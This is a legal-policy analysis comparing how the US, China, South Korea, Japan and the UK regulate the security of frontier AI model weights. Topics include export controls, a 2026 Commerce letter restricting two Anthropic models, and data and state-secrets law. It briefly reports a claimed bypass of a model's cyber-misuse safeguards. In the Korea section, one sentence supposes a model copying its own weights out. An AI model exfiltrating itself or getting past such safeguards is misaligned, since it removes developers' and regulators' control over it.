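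More than a year later, the rule was still in the regulations. The official text of 17 August 2026 includes the section on foreign-made weights and its references to 4E091. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) therefore describes a policy of non-enforcement, although many other commentators call the rule rescinded. In principle, officials can start enforcing an existing rule more easily than they can write a new one, but a company that had relied on the announcement would have a strong complaint if they did so without warning.

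There is no sign yet of the replacement, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) was still expecting in June 2026. When the department wanted to restrict two models that month, it did not rely on 4E091, which suggests that it no longer intends to use the entry.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something, with immediate effect. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before the company could transfer its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties in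 the letter.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to find software vulnerabilities. The government believed someone had bypassed them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

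The letter required a licence for access by foreign nationals, but within hours Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone worldwide. It could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals.

The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export control expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was a rule against exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule addresses the fear of foreign spies, but it is hard to see how it justifies a ban on civilians in countries such as Canada.

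Four members of the House, including Jay Obernolte, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

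### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The weights are more likely to qualify as controlled technology than anything else the letter could cover, and Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export law. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that it might deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

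To stop foreign customers from using the model, the department had to treat their use as an export. This conflicts with the bureau's earlier position. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

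The department's best argument may be based on distillation. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, giving the rival access resembles slowly transferring the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. It compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which a programmer laboriously works back from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to readable source code. The regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export, even though the code can be reverse engineered.

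Rozenshtein raises another theory, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. This avoids the problem of access, since the customer receives the answer. But the letter named the models, not any type of answer, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with weapons.

The department's reading would also weaken an incentive to keep weights secure. If hosting a model for foreign customers needs the same licence as sending them copies, export law gives a company less reason to choose hosting, which keeps the weights much safer.

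Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. The department withdrew its controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether hosted access is an export.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers on 1 July.

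In return, Anthropic committed to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving the two models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). "Security risks" could include threats to the weights, but none of these commitments obviously requires Anthropic to protect the weights better. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

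Executive Order 14409's review of new models is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not take part. Commerce could likewise demand stronger weight security as a condition of granting a licence or withdrawing a control. A company facing a worldwide shutdown would probably agree quickly, whatever the legal merits. The resulting standard might be demanding, but it would apply only to that company and could remain secret.

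In a 3 August letter, five senators called for Congress to replace this approach with a public framework (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They worried that customers who could not rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones, many of which anyone can download.

### The free speech objection

Weights are information, and a law that requires a government licence to share information may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. On this view, a researcher should not need a licence to send weights to a colleague in Brazil, just as they would not need one to send a scientific paper.

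One argument against treating model weights as speech is that they are closer to a machine than to a message. People don't read weights to learn what their developer thinks, and the government wants to control them because of what a computer can do with them. Export law already makes a similar distinction for encryption source code, which is outside the regulations when printed in a book but generally subject to them in electronic form. The case for treating weights as speech seems weaker than the case for source code, which programmers can read. But researchers study and modify weights, and a court might find some expression in that work or in the choices that went into training.

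Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems wise, since the protections would be a much smaller burden than losing the whole system in court. The June letter is a poor model for such a system because it arrived without notice and its restrictions had no end date. The senators asked what chance a company has to submit evidence, how long officials may take to decide, and how the company can appeal. Clear answers would also help a licensing law survive a constitutional challenge.

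The First Amendment objection is strongest against a ban on publishing weights. The exemption for published material avoids most of that conflict, and the Harvard essay describes it as broadly reflecting First Amendment values. If the replacement for the diffusion rule also tried to cover open-weight models, the courts would probably have to decide whether weights are speech. The objection has much less force against a duty to secure weights that a company wants to keep secret, because securing the file does not prevent the company from saying anything.

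## China: data security, state secrets and export law

China has no statute that expressly requires AI developers to secure model weights. Its general laws on data, computer networks, state secrets and technology exports are broad enough that some of them almost certainly cover weights. How much protection they require depends largely on how officials grade the weights, and no authority has publicly graded any company's weights. The export controls that the government proposed in October 2026 for the most advanced models would come closer to regulating weights directly.

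### Whether weights count as important data

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. A file of weights is an electronic record, so the definition almost certainly covers it. Every company that handles data must have a security management system, train its staff and take technical measures to protect it. This basic duty is the same for routine business records and frontier model weights, and the law does not specify what measures would be enough.

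The stricter duties apply to two higher grades of data. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect in January 2025, define "important data" as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked, stole or tampered with it. "Core data", the top grade, is data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests.

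A frontier model's weights could plausibly qualify as important data. The industry ministry's data rules, in force since 2023, cover data that software companies produce in research and development. Under those rules, data is important if its loss would affect key fields related to national security, which include artificial intelligence. The weights of a model that can find flaws in the software of banks and power stations seem to fit this description.

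This reading has two difficulties. First, the 2025 definition covers only data from specific fields, groups or regions, or data that reaches a certain precision and scale. That wording suits detailed maps and large collections of health records better than model weights. Second, the grade depends on a procedure in which companies must identify and declare data that may be important, and the authorities then confirm it by telling the company or publishing a notice. If the authorities have not confirmed a company's weights as important, the company can reasonably treat them as ordinary data, at least when it sends them abroad, because the regulations expressly excuse it from the export assessment for important data.

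The published catalogues don't specify whether companies need clearance to export model weights. In 2024, Beijing's free trade zone issued a list of data that requires export clearance in five sectors, including AI, but the AI entries cover training data, not the models themselves. The authorities may have graded some developers' weights privately, in which case only those companies would know.

Weights might also get a higher grade if the model was trained on important data, because models can memorise parts of their training data and could reveal them to whoever holds the weights. The national standard on grading data, issued in 2024, has separate guidance for data derived from other data. An official could use that guidance to argue that weights should inherit the grade of the training data. This is an inference, since the standard does not discuss weights.

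### What a higher grade would require

If the authorities confirmed a company's weights as important data, the company would have to make a senior person and a department responsible for their security. It would have to assess the risks every year and send the report to the regulator. It would also have to assess the risks before giving the weights to another company, such as a cloud provider, and pass a government security assessment before sending them abroad.

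The industry ministry's rules require companies to store important data with encryption or similar protections, keep backups, and have staff in key positions sign a statement of their responsibilities. The backup requirement suits weights less well than most data, where the main danger is often loss. The main danger with weights is that someone else gets a copy, and each backup is another copy to guard.

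These duties are more demanding than California's in one respect, because officials receive a risk assessment every year without having to open an investigation. They are less specific than the EU's code of practice about what defences are needed. For example, neither the law nor the 2025 regulations require a register of every copy of the weights or limits on how fast data can leave a server.

The fines are small by the standards of the industry. A company that neglects its data security duties and suffers a large leak can be fined up to 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000). The maximum is 10 million yuan for violating the rules on core data in a way that harms national security. But the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, which would worry a large developer much more.

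### The graded protection scheme for networks

The Cybersecurity Law regulates the systems that hold data. The police supervise its graded protection scheme, which predates the law and sorts computer systems into five levels by how much harm a compromise would cause. Companies propose a level for each system. They must file that level with the police if it is 2 or higher, and an approved outside firm must regularly test systems at level 3 or higher.

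The national standard that sets the requirements for each level also describes the attacker a system should withstand. This makes it the nearest Chinese equivalent to RAND's security levels.

| Level | Harm if someone compromises the system | Outside attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to individuals or companies | A person with very few resources |
| 2 | Serious harm to them, or harm to public order | A small group with few resources |
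| 3 | Serious harm to public order, or harm to national security | An organised group with fairly rich resources |
| 4 | Extremely serious harm to public order, or serious harm to national security | A state or hostile organisation with rich resources |
| 5 | Extremely serious harm to national security | Not described in the public standard |

Levels 3 and 4 of the Chinese standard are less like RAND's SL3 and SL4 in practice than they sound. RAND wrote its lists of controls specifically for model weights. A company satisfies the Chinese standard by passing a test against a list of general controls, such as access limits, intrusion detection, logging and encryption, which a hospital or a tax office would also need. A developer could pass at level 3 and still let too many engineers copy the weights.

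A training cluster and the chatbot that a company later builds could be separate systems with separate grades, so the cluster does not automatically get the chatbot's level. When a company grades the cluster, it has to consider harm from the loss of information as well as from an outage, so the theft of a dangerous model should count. Still, a company that sees the cluster as an internal research tool may well propose level 2, and the police would need to understand what the model can do before they could object.

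Under this scheme, the government sets the security standard and an outsider tests whether companies meet it, whereas the laws of California and New York let a company choose its own standard. The scheme has no computing threshold, so it covers small developers and firms that host other companies' models.

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, computing infrastructure and training data, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives developers no new duty to protect weights. Other amendments, which matter more for weights, raised the fines for security failures. A failure that leads to a large data leak can now bring a fine of up to 2 million yuan, even if the data was never graded as important.

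### Hours to report a theft

China's deadlines for reporting a security breach are much shorter than those in Europe or America. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took effect in November 2025. They require ordinary companies to report a sufficiently serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one.

An incident is serious enough to report if important data is stolen and the theft poses a substantial threat to national security, or if the incident causes direct economic losses of more than 5 million yuan. The economic condition could cover stolen weights that nobody has graded. A frontier model costs far more than that to train, but the company still has its own copy after a theft and could argue that lost sales are an indirect loss. A cautious company would presumably report the theft anyway.

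If a spy copied an unreleased model from a data centre in Hangzhou and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably have to tell the regulator within hours of discovering it. A company in San Francisco would have no such duty under California's clause on weights. The Chinese developer would report to domestic authorities, but the rules do not require anyone to warn a foreign government.

### State secrets, work secrets and travel

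The strictest protection would come from the State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in February 2024. The law covers secrets in science and technology, but information becomes a state secret only when a body with classification authority formally designates it. State bodies at certain levels have that authority, as do units they authorise, so a private company cannot classify its own model without such authorisation. Officials could classify technology that a company develops for the military or on a secret government project.

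If a developer's weights were classified as state secrets, the developer could not connect computers holding them to the internet without the protections that secrecy standards require. In practice, this means keeping the computers on an isolated network, similar to what RAND recommends at SL5. Staff with access to the weights would need vetting, training and permission to leave China, and they would face limits on travel and new jobs for a period after leaving the post.

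A classified model would therefore be almost useless as a commercial product. The company could not serve it to the public from the isolated network, and publishing the weights would be a crime. This is probably why there is no public sign that officials have classified a commercial model, although a classification might never become public.

The 2024 revision also added "work secrets" to the law. These are matters that a state body or unit produces or obtains while performing its functions, and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effects if leaked. A company that adapts a model for a ministry might have to protect the ministry's documents under this provision. The provision would not naturally cover weights that the company trained for its own customers, since the company is not performing a state function.

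Chinese AI researchers have reportedly faced travel limits without any known classification decision. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent was holding their passports. Neither report identified a legal order. The government can legally stop citizens from leaving if it believes their departure may endanger national security, but informal pressure may have been enough.

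These travel limits protect know-how, which an engineer can carry abroad in their head, more than they protect weights. But they also make it harder for a foreign agency to recruit an engineer who could copy the weights.

### China's AI rules

China's AI-specific rules contain little about theft. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover training data, harmful content, users' rights and registration with the regulator. They do not mention weights and exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. The 2025 data regulations have one article on generative AI, which requires providers to manage the security of training data.

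The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, lists the theft of a model's parameters among the risks of AI. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

### The export proposal of October 2026

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Before 2026 it included a few AI technologies, such as the kind of personalised recommendation technology that TikTok uses, which a 2020 revision added. In July 2026, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

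On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. The additions were still only proposed when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) was published on 2 November. However, the announcement immediately required companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and this requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

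According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui, 2026), the draft would ban the export of models trained on China's core data and require a licence to export models trained on important data. It would also require a licence to export the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable.

The first condition is the same as California's threshold, but a company needs to meet only one of the three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the second limit, but Rong notes that it ranks in the top ten. The ranking test will be awkward to apply because a model can leave the top ten when a company in another country releases a better one, and it is unclear whose ranking would count.

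The data tests apply to models of any size, so they give a company a new reason to find out how officials have graded its training data. They also link the export rules to the Data Security Law. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) explains that even a small model would need an export licence if its developer trained it on important data. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, and its explanation is a good guide to official thinking but not a binding interpretation.

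### Which transfers need permission

A company would need a licence if restricted technology moved from China to another country. The commerce ministry's spokesperson applied this test to the usual ways of selling a model abroad.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use it through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
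| Installs a lightweight version on customers' devices | Outside the controls |
| Deploys it abroad on the company's own cloud | Automatic licence available |
| Deploys it abroad on someone else's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence available |
| Transfers technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Deploying a large model abroad normally means sending the weights there, so the proposal would control the movement of weights even if the final catalogue does not use the word "weights". The ministry's proposal does not restrict API customers, which is the opposite of the position the US Commerce Department took in its June letter to Anthropic.

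China's export rules are therefore less strict for a developer that keeps control of its weights. A developer that serves Brazilian customers from Shanghai needs no licence, one that puts the weights on its own servers in São Paulo can get a licence automatically, and one that hands them to a Brazilian company has to persuade the ministry to grant one. The spokesperson described the risks of using a company's own overseas cloud as relatively controllable. The export rules don't require good server security, so a developer could keep badly protected weights in China and still comply fully.

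A theft of model weights would not normally be an export by the developer, because China's regulations on technology trade cover only transfers made through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The thief may be guilty of other crimes, including trade secret offences. The interim registration form records the two parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and its price, but the ministry's published list of the form's main items does not include how either party will protect the weights.

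The spokesperson gave misuse as one reason for the proposal, saying that non-state actors or malicious entities that obtained technology for generating malicious code could endanger "国家安全和人类共同安全" (national security and the common security of humanity). The draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for creating and varying malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. Strong general-purpose models can do both. If the ministry treated such a model as malicious code technology, its developer could not export the weights at all, but the spokesperson said nothing to suggest so broad a reading.

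Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) puts more weight on keeping core technology from leaving China. The two aims overlap when the recipient is a criminal group but can conflict when a company wants to publish a dangerous model that also brings China influence and customers.

### Companies that give their weights away

A duty to secure weights serves little purpose for a model that is already public, and many of China's leading developers publish their models. DeepSeek has put the full weights of V4-Pro on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download within a week of the export proposal.

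The proposal mostly accepts open releases. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models that are already open would be exempt, and future open releases could receive automatic licences. The spokesperson said that companies could export essentially as soon as they had filed. Publishing a restricted model would still count as an export, which the company would have to report to the government first. If officials later decided that a model was too dangerous to release, they could withdraw the automatic licensing and would already have a procedure for refusing permission.

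The automatic licence would apply only to restricted technology. A company could not publish a model trained on core data, because the draft bans exporting such a model altogether.

As with the American diffusion rule, a company could publish a restricted model more easily than it could share it with one foreign customer. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, for example, has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, and Rong notes that it therefore does not qualify for the exemption for public technology. Baidu could avoid much of the licensing burden by publishing the weights, which is a strange incentive if the government is worried about malicious users.

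Yuyuan Tantian defends open weights on safety grounds. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights let universities, small companies and governments look for dangers themselves. This is a real benefit, but the developer cannot withdraw the weights if the tests find a danger.

A security duty still matters for a company that plans to publish its model's weights. The model may spend months in training and testing before release, and a thief could take the weights before anyone has finished checking what the model can do. The company may also decide after testing not to release it. China's data and network laws apply throughout this period, whereas companies can dispute whether the EU AI Act's security duty begins before a model reaches the market.

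### What the authorities have enforced

China sometimes punishes violations of its data laws severely. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, mostly for violations involving personal information. There is no publicly known case of the authorities punishing a developer for protecting its weights badly. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database of chat records and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed off access, and no Chinese penalty became public. The database did not hold weights, but the graded protection scheme is meant to prevent this sort of basic failure.

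The new export registration has begun to operate. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company immediately replied to requests for comment. If the account is right, the ministry processed the first cases in under a week, so it probably did not examine the companies' security in much depth.

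Beijing's most forceful intervention has been over the ownership of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that it was independent again.

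Rong argues that the case helped to produce the October proposal, which would require companies to register when a listed technology comes under foreign ownership or control. The government had used investment law to stop Meta from buying technology, but it has not publicly used any law to make a Chinese developer protect its weights from theft.

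## South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom: gaps in the duty

South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom have no AI statute that expressly requires developers to secure model weights. South Korea comes closest, because its AI law requires developers of the largest models to manage safety risks, and weight theft is arguably one of them. Japan's AI law relies on cooperation, and the UK has no frontier AI law. In each country, other laws protect weights in some circumstances.

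### South Korea's duty to manage risks

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials considered the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That is debatable, since California's SB 53 had taken effect three weeks earlier and the EU's duties had applied since August 2025.

Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Park (2026) translates the article in full in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*.

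The Act's enforcement decree limits this duty to AI trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as California's. The AI must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Park found that no Korean model had reached the compute threshold by early 2026. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. So Article 32 seems to apply mainly to American companies that serve Korean customers. The larger ones must appoint a representative in Korea. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises US companies to assess their compliance before they launch there.

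### Whether "safety" includes theft

No article heading in the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English text (2026) concerns model security. Article 32 refers only to "safety", which the Act does not define. *A Legal Analysis of the Concept of Safety under Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (김 and 홍, 2026) criticises Article 32 for not separating AI safety, which includes keeping a model controllable, from AI security, which includes protecting it from theft. The paper proposes dividing the article into a duty for each.

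The present wording can reasonably be read as already covering theft. Article 32 requires the company to reduce the risk that a model endangers life at every stage, and a criminal group that steals a model could use it to attack a hospital. Korean law also sometimes uses the same word, "safety" (안전성), for security. For example, the Personal Information Protection Act requires companies to ensure the "safety" of personal data with technical, managerial and physical measures against loss, theft and leaks.

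However, unlike that Act, Article 32 does not explicitly mention theft. It also protects the safety of an "AI system", which CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines as a system that infers results such as predictions and decisions. Stored weights infer nothing until someone runs them, so they may fall outside this definition. A software industry group has separately complained that the rules do not make clear whether the duties apply to models or to the systems that contain them.

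The provision's history also counts against the broad reading. Park describes the Act as a less stringent version of the EU's and says that Article 32 drew partly on California's SB 1047. Both texts had a separate cybersecurity clause, and the Korean legislature adopted neither clause. A court could infer that the legislature meant to leave security out.

A careful developer should probably include theft in its Article 32 risk assessment. But a developer that left it out would have a reasonable defence, and one that included it could still decide for itself how much protection was enough.

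### The draft rules on incidents

On the day the Act took effect, the ministry published guidelines on assessing risks, responding to incidents and submitting results, but Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* (2026) describes them as a reference tool. A binding notice was still a draft in August 2026.

South Korea's draft notice defines risk as the likelihood of infringing a person's life, body or fundamental rights, together with the severity of the potential harm. BSA, a software group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, quotes this definition in its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The Korean version of BSA's filing adds that the definition applies across the AI lifecycle. An earlier draft, which BKL's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines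 under the Framework Act* (2025) summarises, tied risk to the "use" of an AI system. The newer wording is slightly more helpful for weight security, because a thief can take a model before anyone has used it.

The definition of a safety incident is much less helpful. It requires that a risk has materialised, or that serious harm to public safety has occurred, because of "a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". An engineer selling a copy of the weights is not a malfunction of the AI, so the developer would probably have nothing to report under the notice. That might still be true if the buyer used the model to attack a hospital, since the model would be working as the buyer intended.

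A model that copied its own weights out might be different, because that looks like a malfunction. BSA points out that the fundamental rights in Korea's constitution include property. Losing exclusive control over a valuable file could conceivably infringe the developer's property rights, even if nobody was hurt. The drafters probably didn't have this in mind.

When an incident qualifies, the draft requires the company to report it within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Within seven days of that report the company must describe its initial response, and within 15 days of the report it must explain the cause, harm and remedies. BSA wants more time and a narrower definition of an incident, limited to specified harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. It cites California's definition of a critical safety incident for comparison, but quotes the broader version from the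 state's whistleblower provisions instead of the one that governs reporting.

The notice would also cover a company whose substantial changes to someone else's model bring that model within Article 32, since fine-tuning counts towards the compute total. Such a company usually has its own copy of the weights, which a thief could target. BSA objects that the company would have to assess risks from training it never saw. This objection is weaker for security, because the company can protect its copy without knowing how the original developer trained the model.

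Weak security would carry little financial risk under the Act. BKL lists fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failing to notify users, appoint a representative or obey a corrective order. So a company that neglected Article 32 would apparently be fined only if it also ignored an order to fix the problem. Park says the ministry has suspended fines for the first year and will investigate only significant cases, such as loss of life or human rights abuses. The ministry would therefore probably not investigate a theft with no identifiable victim.

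A separate law, the Network Act, fills part of the reporting gap. It requires online service providers to report hacks to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of them, whether or not anyone is hurt. This should cover an outsider who breaks into a chatbot company's servers and copies its weights, but it applies less clearly to an employee who copies them with valid access. Penalties may become heavier, as the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office* reported that the government planned punitive fines after repeated hacks of telecommunications companies and online platforms. The ministry has also issued guidelines on AI security threats and on testing AI by attacking it, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026).

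### Korea's industrial technology law

South Korea already has a law that could impose a strong duty to secure weights. The 2006 Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology lets the industry ministry designate "national core technologies". These are technologies of high economic value whose leakage abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy.

A company that holds such a technology must set up protected zones, control who enters them, and manage the specialists who know how the technology works. If a leak occurs or seems likely, it must immediately tell the industry ministry and the intelligence or investigative authorities. This trigger is better than California's because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, and the company must report before the loss is certain. The company also needs government approval to export a core technology developed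 with state research funding, and must notify the government before exporting any other core technology. Anyone who leaks a core technology for use abroad faces at least three years in prison and, since July 2025, a fine of up to 6.5 billion won.

These duties would suit model weights fairly well. The law grew out of concern about companies losing chip and display technology to foreign rivals, often through their own engineers, and experts generally regard insiders as a major threat to weights too. But the law applies only to technologies on the ministry's list, which has more than 70 entries in fields such as memory chips, displays, batteries and shipbuilding. AI model weights do not appear to be among them, and an entry for memory chips would cover a chip design but not the model that runs on the chip. A company can apply to the ministry to find out whether its technology falls under an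 existing entry, and since 2025 the ministry can tell a company to apply.

The ministry could fill the gap without a new statute by adding model weights to the list of core technologies. It would then have to reconcile the designation with the government's plans for AI. The Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025 that the science ministry wanted a Korean model among the world's top ten by 2026 and intended to provide the state-backed models as open source. If the weights of those models were a core technology, publishing them would send protected technology abroad. The ministry could exempt published models, but the designation would then protect only a small number of closed ones.

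Most of Korea's best-known recent models seem to come from the state-backed national project. Digital Today reported that Stanford University would recognise eight notable Korean models from 2025, including ones from LG, Naver, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, and that five of the eight came from the project. As with China's open models, a duty to secure their weights would matter mainly before release.

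Amendments to the decree under South Korea's AI Framework Act, due to take effect in July 2026, do not obviously narrow the gap in the duty to secure model weights. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes changes to public procurement and to the definition of groups with poor access to AI.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is mostly a plan to encourage AI research and use. Park calls it a "soft law" approach that relies on guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. The Act has no compute threshold, no separate duties for frontier developers and no clause on weights. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance or advice. The government could in theory advise a developer to improve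 its security after a theft, but the developer could decline without breaking the Act.

Japan's voluntary guidance is much more specific. Under the government's AI Guidelines for Business, first published in 2024, developers of advanced AI should follow the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The code calls for physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The recitals to the EU's AI Act contain almost the same list, but there it supports a legal duty.

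Other Japanese guidance deals with attacks on AI more generally. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, identifies 11 types of attack and links them to effects such as information leaks and wasted computing power. It concentrates on attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI, so a company that followed only this guide could still lose its weights through older methods, such as bribing an engineer to copy a file. In March 2026, Japan's communications ministry published its own guidelines on technical measures for AI security, which also have no legal force.

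Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that Japan has more recently adopted a code of principles for generative AI developers and providers, but the code is probably not meant to secure model weights. An earlier government draft concerned transparency and intellectual property, particularly the use of copyrighted works in training, and asked companies to comply or explain why they had not.

### Japan's economic security laws

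Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which deals with technology that matters to national security, imposes no general duty on AI developers to protect their models. Its four parts cover supplies of critical goods, the equipment that essential infrastructure companies buy, support for important research, and secrecy for sensitive patent applications.

Parts of the Act could still apply to some developers. If a company joins a government-backed research project, it may have to keep information from that project confidential. If a power company wants to install a new computer system, officials may examine the supplier and the security risks first. Neither rule would normally cover the weights of a model that a company trained with its own money for the general public.

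Japan's 2024 law on critical economic security information, in force since May 2025, created security clearances for people who handle government-designated sensitive economic information. A developer that received such information would have to protect it and let only cleared staff handle it. But the law protects information that the government holds and shares, so a company's own weights would not ordinarily qualify. A private Chinese developer is in a similar position under the State Secrets Law.

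Japan's export control law covers transfers of certain technologies with military uses, including transfers by a company in Japan to some people under strong foreign influence. It has no known entry for the weights of general-purpose models. A developer might need a licence if its model were specially designed for a controlled weapon, but the law, unlike the former American diffusion rule, does not use training compute to identify dangerous models.

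Japan's trade secret law gives companies a further reason to protect their weights, because they can lose the law's protection if they do not keep the weights secret. But a Japanese developer would probably not break any law by leaving its weights exposed, unless the file also contained something like personal data.

### Britain's voluntary code

The UK's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but no such statute exists. Lord Holmes has proposed a bill to create an AI authority, but it has not become law either.

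The main British document on the subject is the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which the government published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Developers should keep an inventory of their AI assets, control access to them, use separate environments for development, and prepare for security incidents. They should also give "proportionate" protection to weights that could be confidential. The code does not specify which attackers that protection should stop, so "proportionate" is about as unclear as "adequate" in the EU's AI Act.

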